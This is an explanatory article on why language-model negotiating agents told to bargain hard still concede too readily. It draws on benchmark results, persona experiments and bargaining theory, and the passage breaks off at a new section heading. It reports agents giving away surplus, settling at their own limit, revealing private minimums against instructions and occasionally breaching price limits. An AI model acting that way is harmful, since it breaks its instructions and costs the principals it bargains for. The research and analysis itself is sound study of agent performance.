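# Why language-model negotiators told to bargain hard still concede too readily

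## Bargaining, and how a language model is set to do it

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. When connected to tools, it becomes an agent, and what it writes can book a meeting or commit someone to a price. People and firms have begun to let such agents negotiate for them. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of whether agents act in their users' interests, uses a long-standing term from economics and law, "principal", for the person or firm an agent acts for. The other side is the counterpart, which may be a person, a program or another model. A principal will usually want the agent to bargain hard and can say so in a sentence, but the agent can follow that instruction in its tone and still give ground on the price.

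*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints in full one short negotiation over a bottle of men's cologne listed at $70. The buyer and seller were copies of the same model, one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The buyer had a budget of $56 and was told to get the price "as low as possible", with a reminder that the goal was to spend as little as it could and "not just reaching your budget". The seller's cost was $23.24, which the buyer could not see. The buyer opened at $50, and the seller refused and asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56, adding that this was its maximum, and the seller accepted.

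The seller would have made a profit at any price above $23.24, so $32.76 of the $56 price was open to bargaining, and the buyer won none of it. A principal who saw only the receipt might still be pleased, since $56 is 20% off the list price and within the budget. The instruction gave the buyer a goal but no particular character, unlike an instruction to be ruthless or selfish. Describing exactly what went wrong requires a few terms from the economics of bargaining.

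### Limits, range and share

Each side in a price negotiation has a reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. The prices that both would accept make up the bargaining range, which the literature calls the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer will go up to $235,000 and the seller down to $225,000, so the range is $10,000 wide. Because the asking price is $5,000 above the top of the range, any sale requires a discount of at least $5,000, and a buyer who gets only that much is still paying their maximum.

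Sometimes the range of prices acceptable to both sides is empty. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a used laptop whose buyer will pay at most $850 and whose seller needs at least $1,100. The right result is an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal. Since neither side sees the other's limit, they have to discover by bargaining that no price suits both. An impasse is a loss only when both sides would have accepted some price.

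A party's outside option is what it has if the negotiation ends in an impasse. A sensible reservation price depends on it: a buyer who can get the same laptop elsewhere for $900 has no reason to pay this seller $950, whatever the budget. Experimenters often simplify the outside option. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated price negotiations, assigns each side a reservation price and fixes the outside option at zero. Liu and colleagues also score an impasse at zero. Under that scoring, a deal exactly at a party's limit is worth the same as no deal, so the cologne buyer would have served its principal equally well by walking away.

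The width of the bargaining range is the surplus, the total gain that a deal creates for the two sides together. The surplus share is the fraction of it that one side captures. For the buyer,

surplus share = (buyer's maximum − deal price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum).

Suppose a seller would take $60, a buyer would pay $100, and they settle at $92. The buyer's share is (100 − 92) ÷ (100 − 60), or 8 ÷ 40, which is 20%. The seller has the other 80%. A side's share is 0 at its own reservation price and 1 at the other side's, and the two shares always add up to 1. A buyer who pays more than its limit has a negative share, which at $104 would be −10%. Because the share is a fraction, it can be used to compare deals on goods as different as a house and a bottle of cologne. If the cologne seller had accepted the opening $50, the buyer's share would have been about 18%.

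The same fraction has several names. Liu and colleagues call it the bargained ratio, and Microsoft uses "outcome optimality" for a version that also covers things other than prices, such as meeting times. A bigger problem is that the measures treat impasses differently. Liu and colleagues include only completed deals, while the headline measure of Zhang and colleagues, surplus efficiency, averages over every negotiation in which a deal was possible and counts each impasse as zero. Surplus efficiency therefore equals the rate of agreement multiplied by the average share in the deals that closed. A soft buyer that closes every deal at a share of 30% and a stubborn buyer that closes half of them at 60% both score 30%.

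A share describes only the final deal, not the offers that led to it. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate those offers with a second laptop example, in which the buyer's maximum is $1,200 and the seller's minimum is $900. The seller opens at $1,400 and the buyer offers $950. The seller then asks for $1,150, the buyer offers $1,050, and the seller accepts. A concession is a move from one's last offer towards the counterpart's position, so the seller's second offer conceded $250 and the buyer's conceded $100. The deal splits the $300 surplus evenly. If the buyer had accepted $1,150, its share would have been one sixth.

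The opening offer is an anchor that sets the range within which later offers move. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, take the idea from the psychology of human judgement, where people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they get. The cologne buyer opened at $50, which left it six dollars of room, and it gave up all six at the first refusal. Over-concession means giving up more, or sooner, than a deal with that counterpart required, and detecting it means looking at the whole series of offers, not only the last.

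### From instructions to a binding offer

People who build negotiating agents often use an existing model unchanged. They write the software that carries offers back and forth, and they also write a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives at the start of the conversation.

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) write the prompt as a form with separate fields. One buyer's form contains its role (Player Blue), its goal (to buy an item called X), its private limit (60 units of an invented currency) and its "social behaviour", which casts it as a "cutthroat negotiator" who should push aggressively and spend as little as possible. The last field is the persona. A tough persona assigns the agent a hard, selfish, aggressive or adversarial bargaining role. This one contains no number. The limit stops the buyer from paying more than 60, but the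 model has to infer everything below that, including the opening offer and the size of each concession, from a brief description of a character.

Other prompts are more detailed. The one Bergemann and colleagues use includes the formula for the agent's gain, a step-by-step check against the limit, and bargaining advice, such as opening aggressively and making each concession smaller than the last.

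At every turn the model receives the prompt and the negotiation so far, then writes a reply in a fixed format. In the cologne sale, a reply had three parts: a thought, a line of dialogue and an action. The software removed the thought and passed the rest to the counterpart. This design has hardly changed since 2024, when Bianchi and colleagues had their agents put reasoning, message and proposed trade between separate tags and hid the reasoning from the other side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers supply-chain contracts, the reply is a small data record. The action, a message and, when the agent is proposing, a quantity and a payment are public, while the agent's reasoning and its current belief about what type of buyer it faces are kept private.

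Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price mentioned in free conversation might be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and that software cannot reliably tell which. Their agents therefore make binding offers through tool calls, which are structured commands that a program executes, and use a separate command for talking, which does not bind them.

This separation is useful for studying tough personas, because a message can sound firm while the offer attached to it concedes a lot. Suppose the buyer with a maximum of $100 writes that it has never seen such a shameless price and will not be pushed around, but raises its offer from $70 to $90. It has still conceded $20, which is half of the bargaining range in that example. The messages can also affect the bargaining themselves. When the cologne buyer said that $56 was its maximum, the statement wasn't binding, but it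 left the seller no reason to hope for more or to take less.

Besides making offers, an agent can accept, reject or walk away, but the same action can follow different rules in different studies. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, an agent that rejects an offer can wait for a better one, and a separate command ends the talks. In Jeon and colleagues' game, a rejection ends the negotiation, so an agent can refuse a price and carry on only by making a counter-offer. Zhang and colleagues do not let an agent retreat from a price it has already offered, so every concession is permanent. An agent that looks timid under one set of rules may therefore be one that has more to lose by rejecting an offer.

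The number of rounds is also limited, to six in the cologne sale and ten in the laptop simulator. If the rounds run out, the result is an impasse. The limit can put pressure on either side. In the cologne sale, the seller cited "before running out of turns" in its private reasoning as a reason to close quickly, although it was only the second round.

The counterpart in these experiments is usually another language model, with its own prompt and its own hidden limit. This makes results harder to interpret, since a good price may reflect a weak seller. Zhang and colleagues replaced the second model with a program that follows fixed rules they designed, so that differences in outcome come from the agent under test. Microsoft still uses a language model as the counterpart, but the same one against every agent.

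### Three kinds of model

The same prompt can produce different bargaining from different models, and much depends on what sort of training a model has had.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it produces a likely continuation. It has no particular tendency to answer questions or obey a system prompt. To make it bargain, a researcher would write the opening of a transcript between a buyer and a seller and let the model continue with the buyer's lines. How hard the buyer bargained would depend on that opening and on the hagglers in the model's training text.

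An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Developers usually start by training it to imitate examples of good replies. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how people would judge new answers. The developers then adjust the language model in many small steps so that its answers earn higher predicted scores.

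RLHF rewards answers that a reader approves of. Liu and colleagues name helpfulness and safety as typical of the qualities rewarded. The price a principal ends up paying affects the reward only if the answers being compared are moves in a negotiation and the rater knows both parties' limits. A model trained this way need not be a soft bargainer, since a person may well prefer an answer in which the agent holds out if the request asked for that.

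A reasoning model has learned to write out a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Developers rely heavily on training problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward depends on whether the result is correct rather than on whether people like it. Bergemann and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned this way from mathematics and coding problems. Reasoning models are generally trained as assistants too, so the category overlaps with instruction-tuned models. Some models can run with the long reasoning switched on or off, which allows a closer comparison than two unrelated models would.

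A thought field in the reply format does not make a model a reasoning model. The cologne buyer was an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and it filled in a thought at each turn because the format demanded one. (One of those thoughts described the seller's $60 as "still within my budget ($56)".)

Liu and colleagues call this same Qwen model "base", meaning that it has had no training in negotiation. It has had considerable training as an assistant, so "the untrained assistant model" is a safer name. Its $56 bottle of cologne is not evidence of how a base model in the strict sense, one with no assistant training, would have bargained.

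## When a concession is too early or too large

Most deals need a concession from at least one side, so an agent that concedes has not necessarily bargained badly. Judging whether it conceded too much requires knowing the smallest concession the counterpart would have accepted. A transcript shows what the agent gave up, but that minimum depends on the counterpart's limit and habits, which are usually hidden.

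### Three ways to give too much

An invented seller that follows known rules makes the comparison possible. Its minimum is $60, and the buyer's maximum is $100. The seller asks for $98 in the first round and lowers its price by $2 each round after that. It accepts any offer of at least $80 in the first five rounds, and any offer of at least $72 from the sixth round on. A buyer who knew all this, and lost nothing by waiting, would offer $72 in the sixth round and get 70% of the $40 bargaining range.

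Suppose a buyer opens at $65, the seller asks for $96, and the buyer then jumps to $80. The seller accepts, which leaves the buyer with a 50% share. The buyer conceded early by raising its offer $15 in one step in the second round, and $8 of that increase gained it only a quicker deal. It did this without accepting any offer from the seller or being argued out of a position.

A more cautious buyer offers $62, $64 and $66, then accepts when the seller asks for $92 in the fourth round. Its offers rise by only $4, so it does not concede early, but accepting $92 is a further concession of $26 and leaves it with a poor share, 20%. Someone who looked only at its offers would think it a very tough bargainer.

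A negotiator can also be talked down from its position. In this example, the buyer slowly raises its offer to $72 in the fifth round and calls that final. The seller calls the figure an insult. In the sixth round the buyer offers $76 and the seller accepts, though it would have accepted $72. The buyer had waited long enough and its 60% share is respectable, but it gave away $4 in response to a remark that told it nothing new. Raising the offer would have been sensible if the seller had shown it a rival bid of $75.

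Real transcripts contain the same patterns. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) paired two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, and the prompt described each as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". In one negotiation the buyer could pay up to $1,100 and the seller needed at least $1,000. By the time the seller had come down from $2,000 to $1,100, the buyer had raised its offer only from $1,000 to $1,050. The buyer then accepted $1,100, which left it with no gain from the deal, reasoning that the price equalled its maximum and that it could not negotiate any lower. Agents in earlier versions of the experiment had sometimes treated their limit as a target, so the researchers added repeated warnings that the limit was absolute. After that, agents rarely went past their limits, but this buyer still settled exactly at its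 own.

### Cases that test the definition

Whether a quick even split is an over-concession depends on the seller. A price of $80 in the second round was $8 too high against the seller above, but it would have been right against one who never went below $80. Equal shares are also poor evidence that both sides bargained well. When each of Deng and colleagues' agents knew only its own limit, prices differed from the midpoint of the bargaining range by, on average, no more than 8.7% of its width. The researchers acknowledge that two equally weak bargainers could produce the same result, though they concluded from the transcripts that their own agents were capable.

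A concession may also prevent an impasse. Suppose the buyer at $72 does not know the seller's habits and thinks that repeating its offer has a 40% chance of driving the seller away. Repeating the offer is then worth 60% of the $28 gain, or $16.80. Offering $78, which the buyer is sure the seller will take, is worth $22. Conceding is the better decision, even if the seller would have stayed.

The same $6 concession would be harder to justify for a buyer with less to lose. A buyer with a maximum of $100 gains $28 without the concession and $22 with it, so conceding is worthwhile once the risk of a breakdown exceeds 21% (1 − 22/28). With a maximum of $84, the gains are $12 and $6, and the risk has to exceed 50%. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, bases a model of bargaining on the intuition that the side with the bigger share has less incentive to be tough because it loses more from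 a breakdown. One of Deng and colleagues' sellers, with a minimum of $1,000, held out instead. It turned down $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer ended the talks.

A first offer can be good. If a seller opens at $64 and the buyer with a $100 maximum accepts, the buyer gets 90% of the $60 to $100 range and has given up at most $4. But a buyer that accepts every first offer below its maximum would have accepted $98 just as fast. It takes a series of negotiations with different sellers to distinguish this bad habit from a good decision about one offer. Microsoft's test gives separate scores for an agent's diligence and its results.

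A price well below the list price can still be a good deal for the seller. Suppose someone lists a bicycle at $100, has one other bid of $50, and sells it for $62 to a buyer who would have paid at most $65. The price could only have fallen between $50 and $65, and the seller captured 80% of that range.

### When waiting has a price

All of this assumed that a deal in the sixth round is worth as much as one in the second. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out what rational bargainers do when delay makes a deal worth less. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's slice by δ, a fraction that is close to 1 for a patient player.

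Let x be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes and y the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. If player 2 rejects an offer, it can have y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to it now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that much and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. The same reasoning in reverse gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting the two together,

x = (1 − δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Player 2 accepts at once. If both players have a δ of 0.9, the first to propose keeps 53%, and as both become perfectly patient the split approaches half and half. If player 1's δ is only 0.5 and player 2's is 0.9, player 1 keeps 18%. Player 1 gives away 82% of the pie in its opening offer and could not do better, because player 2 would reject a smaller offer and the delay would halve the value of whatever player 1 went on to win.

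Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost per round. If the first proposer's cost is lower than the other player's, the first proposer gets the entire pie. If it is higher, the first proposer gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost.

Settling early is rational for a side that loses more by waiting, provided each side knows the other's position. Few experiments with language models penalize delay, so impatience doesn't justify a quick concession in most of them, though a deadline or the risk of a walkout still may.

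Deng and colleagues used the formula to estimate how impatiently their agents behaved. They told both sides each other's limits and let the seller open. When the prompts asked for patience, sellers took about 63% of the range. When the prompts described busy agents who wanted to close quickly, "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price", sellers took about 78%. If both sides are equally patient, those shares imply a δ of 0.59 and 0.28, respectively. Nothing in the task penalized waiting, yet the "patient" and "aggressive" buyers conceded as if each extra round would destroy 41% of what they could win. Impatience is one possible explanation, but a high opening price that pulled the buyers' offers upward would produce the same numbers.

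### The shape of a concession

Shah and colleagues tried to measure when concessions happen as well as how large they are. They fitted a curve to each side's successive offers:

y = d + b · tanh(ax − c).

Here x is the turn, y is the offer, d is the centre of the offers, b is half the total movement, a is the pace of that movement, and c shifts it earlier or later. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, so the curve can describe a negotiator who holds firm, gives way and then holds firm again. An older formula, which raises time to a power, can describe only concessions that speed up or slow down.

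The curve gives two summary numbers. Burstiness is the speed of the fastest concession, calculated by rescaling a and b and multiplying them. The rigidity index is 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|a|T), where T is the number of turns and 1.32 ÷ |a| is the length of the stretch in which offers move fastest. An index near 1 means the concessions came in one short burst, and an index near 0 means they continued throughout.

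Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models each play both sides of the house sale 100 times, and compared them with people who had negotiated the same sale in an earlier experiment. The bargaining range was $225,000 to $235,000, and the people's median price was $230,000, the midpoint. In free conversation, the median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. The seller's minimum was $225,000, so a sale at that price left the seller no gain. Sellers run by three of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

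The concession curve is a poor guide to who gave up too much. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had a rigidity of 0.008, against 0.64 for human buyers, and Shah and colleagues suggest that they were over-compliant. But those buyers typically bought at the seller's minimum, capturing the whole bargaining range. GPT-4o-mini's sellers were more rigid than the human sellers (0.74 against 0.72) and typically captured none of it. The index describes when concessions happen, so an agent can score low by spreading out very small ones or high by holding firm at a terrible price.

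Shah and colleagues then varied each side's leverage across six scenarios by changing how strong its alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. A good bargainer should get a better price when it has more leverage. With market information in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's never fell below $233,800. The median for o4-mini was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak, the opposite of what should happen.

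The models clearly did not respond to leverage, but their tendency to settle near the bottom of the range may have a simpler cause. The buyer prompts printed for these scenarios give $225,000 as the buyer's target, which is exactly the seller's minimum. A buyer that opened there may have been following instructions. Each model also played against itself, so a low price could mean that the buyer bargained hard or that the seller conceded too readily.

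### A counterpart with known rules

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, which removes that ambiguity by using a program as the counterpart. For each negotiation, the program draws a hidden type that sets its limit, its urgency and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. This type and the agent's recent behaviour determine how likely the program is to accept and how far it moves. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them.

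Four of the six families of counterpart combine stronger or weaker reactions to the agent's moves with messages that either reflect the counterpart's stance or stay neutral. The other two are a noisy family and a hostile one. Counterparts walk out only when the agent's latest offer is worse than their limit, so an agent whose offer is already inside the range can safely repeat it until the rounds run low, although the agent doesn't know whether its offer is inside.

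Each agent played 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. A deal was possible in 1,200 of them and impossible in the other 600. The agents received a role and a limit but no tough persona, so the scores measure how models bargain by default. Twelve of the 13 models were leading systems of spring 2026, run at their highest reasoning setting. The other, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, was included for comparison.

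Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple rules, under which a negotiator concedes 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. A buyer with a maximum of $100 and a last offer of $50 would next offer $65 under the 30% rule and $50.50 under the 1% rule.

The table covers the negotiations in which a deal was possible. The score is surplus efficiency, which is zero for an impasse. The margin of error is about ±1.5 points.

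| Agent | Deals closed | Share in closed deals | Score | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | holder |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | holder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | holder |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% | balanced |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% | holder |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 97.5% | 63.3% | 61.8% | balanced |
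| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | balanced |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | 98.2% | 61.4% | 60.4% | balanced |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | conceder |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 97.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% | balanced |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | accepter |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | conceder |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | – |
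| 10% rule | 94.5% | 30.7% | 29.0% | – |
| 1% rule | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | refuser |

Only GPT-4o-mini lost to a fixed rule, and it lost to all three. It lost because it walked away from nearly half the deals it could have made, not because it conceded too much. In the deals it did close, its share was better than that of the 1% and 10% rules. In one negotiation it opened at $90 as a seller, when the buyer could pay at most $51.60, and quit after a single counter-offer. Its readiness to walk away helped when no deal was possible. It recognised this and ended all 600 of those negotiations itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 6% and otherwise mostly waited for the counterpart to leave.

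The 1% rule did worst of the three, although its offers barely moved. In nearly all its deals, the negotiator using it ended up accepting the counterpart's price. The buyer who moved slowly from $62 to $66 and then paid $92 did the same. Small concessions alone therefore don't prove that a negotiator is tough.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into styles by the path of their offers, their share of the range between the two sides' limits, and how often deals closed at the model's price rather than the counterpart's. Holders open high (or low, as buyers) and move in small steps. Claude Opus 4.6, selling with a minimum of $49.60 to a buyer with a limit of $82.60, started at $88, went to $83 and sold at $79, an 89% share. Conceders also open ambitiously but soon give way. When Doubao was the seller and made the first offer, it closed in 2.1 rounds on average with a share of 55%, while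 GLM-5.1 took 5.0 rounds and got at least 75%. About 81% of Doubao's deals closed at its own price, but only because that price had become generous. GPT-5.4 was the only accepter, and took the counterpart's price in about a third of its deals. No model changed style when it faced a different family of counterpart.

Doubao's quick deals might make sense if each extra round reduced its gains, as it does for Rubinstein's players. In one variant of the benchmark, models started with $100, had 50 deals to negotiate, and paid $1 a round and $8 a deal. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the longest bargainers, finished with $443 and $416. Grok 4.20, a conceder, finished with $110 on average and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions. Four sessions per model are too few to rank the leaders, but bargaining for longer clearly did not bankrupt them.

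The benchmark also offers indirect evidence that agents concede because of what their counterparts say. All 13 models scored lower when the counterpart's messages reflected its stance than when a counterpart with the same economic rules sent neutral messages. The loss ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5. In a smaller test without any messages, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each gained 4 points of share in the deals they closed. The wording never affected the counterpart program's moves, so the losses must have come from the agents' own reactions to it. Those reactions were not necessarily retreats from a stated position, however.

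Much of GPT-5's shortfall in a separate test came from not knowing the counterpart's limit rather than from conceding too much. It scored 56% when it knew nothing about the counterpart, 64% when it knew everything except the limit, and 97% when it knew the limit too. Some of the shortfall was still avoidable. An automated search for better bargaining instructions raised GPT-5's score from 67% to 78% on a related measure that also rewards walking away from impossible deals, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by about 7 percentage points.

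### Why the rate of deals hides the failure

Every concession makes agreement more likely, so a measure that counts agreements rewards over-concession. An agent that always conceded all the way to its limit would close nearly every possible deal but earn nothing from any of them. In TERMS-Bench, twelve of the models closed between 95.1% and 99.9% of the possible deals. A ranking by that figure would put Doubao first, tied with the 30% rule, and GLM-5.1 twelfth, although GLM-5.1 got the largest share of any agent in the deals it made.

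Checking that an agent respects its limit does not reveal whether it concedes too much. Nine of the 13 models broke their limit in fewer than one negotiation in a thousand, and the worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in about 2%. Almost all the losses came from deals within the limit the principal had set.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in dollars by having agents buy stock for resale in 192 simulated negotiations. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 30% rule each ended a third of them without a deal, but the model made $68,592 and the rule made $48,776.

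## What "be tough" tells a model: character, tone, goal, tactic and limit

A limit protects a principal only from the very worst prices. Getting a better price depends on the rest of the prompt, where someone who writes "be tough" may want a character, a tone, a goal or a tactic, or may only be repeating the limit. Researchers' published prompts show that these requests have little to do with one another.

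Of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality, low agreeableness is the closest to toughness. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents this trait using six adjectives: critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious and hostile. None concerns money, and some describe a manner of speaking as much as a character. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a study of how agents choose partners, uses more neutral descriptions because words like "cold" and "harsh" mix the trait with general unpleasantness.

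Instructions can specify a tone without specifying a character. The persona that Liu and colleagues wrote for an "insulting" cologne seller calls for "insults, threats, and harsh language" and minimal courtesy, but leaves the price open. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a program fixes the counterpart's prices and a model puts them into words. The model has optional settings for aggressiveness, politeness and length, so it can state the same $79 price rudely or politely.

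A goal is what the agent should try to achieve, such as the largest possible gain for its principal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of shopping agents, the buyer's goal is to get the "lowest possible price". The prompt contains three instructions not to go over budget, but its only advice on how to bargain is to use "effective negotiation strategies".

A tactic is an instruction about how to bargain. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) uses five personas for trucking companies, each with an exact opening rate and a description of how the company concedes. The personas also contain hard limits: a minimum rate, a maximum concession per round and conditions for walking away. The model still chooses its counter-offers, but within narrow bounds.

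Some prompts combine several of these, and the parts can conflict. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), the seller's prompt contains a goal, a target price and a list of personality adjectives. The researchers also told buyers to accept if the item was really good or came with perks, because they wanted few negotiations to break down. A buyer who was also given a tough character would have had contradictory instructions. A model can also mistake a limit for a goal. Bianchi and colleagues found that in about 20% of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, misread its production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to sell at.

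### How a rude buyer can pay full price

Here is an invented persona for the buyer of a second-hand lamp, with one sentence each for character, tone, goal, tactic and limit:

> You are cold, suspicious and combative. Be curt, and insult the seller. Spend as little as you can. Open at $40 and never raise your offer by more than $5. Never pay more than $80.

Suppose the seller asks $90 and would take $50. A buyer that received only the first two sentences and the last might call the lamp junk, say that only a fool would ask $90 for it, and offer $80 and not a cent more. The seller accepts. The buyer was combative, curt and insulting and kept to its $80 limit, but its surplus share is zero.

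Adding "spend as little as you can" may not help, because it gives the buyer no way to test whether it has done so. The buyer can always conclude that $80 was the least this seller would take. The instruction to open at $40 does rule out the $80 offer. A buyer could follow it while ignoring everything about character and tone, admiring the lamp and politely offering $40, $45, $50 and then $55. If the seller held out until $55, the buyer's share would be 25 ÷ 30, or 83%.

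That tactic restricts what the buyer offers but not what it accepts, so the buyer could still offer $40 and then accept $78. A more careful prompt would add a rule such as accepting nothing above $60 in the first five rounds.

Ordinary software can enforce rules of this kind, for example by comparing each offer with the last one and blocking a $10 raise. But it cannot determine from a single offer whether the buyer is spending as little as it can. Experiments are needed to show whether the vaguer parts of a persona affect the price.

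### Early personas, 2024

Bianchi and colleagues tested two personas on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For the "cunning" persona, they told the model to be sly, to get more than its opponent, and to humiliate and insult the other side. For the "desperate" persona, they told it to fake desperation and beg. Each persona played 80 rounds of each game against GPT-4 with no persona. In one game, the opponent started with $100 and the two had to agree how to divide it or both get nothing. Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than half. With the cunning persona, it got more than half in 82% of the games that did not end in a tie, but its average takings stayed at about $49 because more games ended with no deal. Feigned desperation did better and raised payoffs by as much as 20%.

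Neither persona specified a price or a schedule of concessions, but the cunning one included a goal, so its effect can't be attributed to insults alone.

In *AgreeMate*, Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) gave aggressive, fair and passive personalities to a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The agents haggled over 30 items from Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. Aggressive buyers generally moved the price in their own favour, most of all against passive sellers. Chatterjee and colleagues also measured fairness on a scale where 1 is a price midway between the two sides' targets, 0 is a price at one side's target, and a negative score is a price beyond it. Aggressive buyers facing fair sellers averaged −0.35. Two passive agents averaged −0.50, so a lopsided price didn't necessarily result from aggression.

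Aggressive pairs made their largest price moves early, which is a poor way to bargain hard. In one transcript, two "aggressive" agents discuss a car charger listed at $12. The buyer suggests $6, and the seller says it wouldn't want to go below $9. The buyer then offers $9.50, the seller asks for $10, and they never reach a deal. A 3-billion-parameter model may simply have lost track of whether it was trying to raise or lower the price, and much larger models are less likely to make this mistake.

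### Seven personas in the same game

Jeon and colleagues ran a larger test with the buying and selling game that Bianchi and colleagues used. The seller's cost is 40, the buyer's maximum is 60, the seller opens, and the talks last at most ten turns. Six 2024-generation models played both roles. Each agent had one of six personas (cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish, cunning or desperate) or none. The researchers worded each persona's prompt in three ways, which reduced the influence of any one phrase. They ran 1,737 games. Pairing every seller's model and persona with every buyer's would take 1,764, so each match-up probably happened about once, and only the averages are very informative.

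The table gives the average price for each persona and converts it to a surplus share.

| Persona | Price as seller | Seller's share | Price as buyer | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 80% | 46.38 | 68% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 75% | 47.04 | 65% |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 58% | 49.04 | 55% |
| None | 47.54 | 38% | 50.99 | 45% |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 38% | 46.74 | 66% |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 19% | 52.39 | 38% |
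| Altruistic | 43.63 | 18% | 52.33 | 38% |

Compared with having no persona, the competitive persona raised a seller's share of the surplus by 42 points and a buyer's by 23. The selfish persona helped about half as much. These averages cover opponents with every persona, so the gains don't come only from pairing tough negotiators with altruistic ones.

The games were also surprisingly one-sided. The side that beat the midpoint price of 50 took more than 90% of the bargaining range on average, with a mean price of 41.35 when that was the buyer and 59.53 when it was the seller. Much of a persona's effect came from changing which side won. Sellers without a persona beat the midpoint in 33% of games, and competitive sellers did so in 65%.

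The wording makes it hard to say which part of a persona affected the results. The competitive buyer was told to be "cutthroat" and also to spend as little as it could, so its persona repeated its goal. The desperate persona, which made a large difference to buyers but none to sellers, may contain an error. In the one game that Jeon and colleagues print, the desperate seller is told to beg "to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the game's currency), which is a buyer's goal. If all the desperate sellers received the same text, the lack of effect on them is weak evidence about desperation.

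The printed game also shows that an agent can stay in character and still settle for a middling price. The seller opens at 80 and pleads hardship. The cutthroat buyer replies that this is "business, not charity" and offers 40, which happens to be the seller's cost. By the end the buyer has raised its offer to 48, and the seller begs for 50. "Fine," the buyer answers, and demands immediate delivery. In its private reasoning, the buyer had noted that it could squeeze the seller further but that the seller might walk away. The seller had privately noted that 48 would give it a profit of 8 and that it would try one last time for 50. The buyer may not have needed to concede the last 2 units, a tenth of the range, and its 50% share was well below the 68% average for its persona.

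Models differed widely in how far a persona moved the price. Jeon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each price from the two language models and two personas in the game, then calculated an index of how much each contributed. The index for the seller's persona was 13.0 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the seller and only 5.1 when GPT-4 Turbo was. Among buyers, it ranged from 3.7 for DeepSeek's model to 5.9 for Claude. The better-performing models were mostly more responsive to personas, though GPT-4o, a strong seller, scored only 8.5 in that role.

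The model mattered at least as much as the persona. Averaged over all personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold at 55.05 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 40.07. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the midpoint in 16 of its 294 games as seller, so it could average that little only by selling below its own cost in other games, breaching even its limit.

### A disagreeable customer

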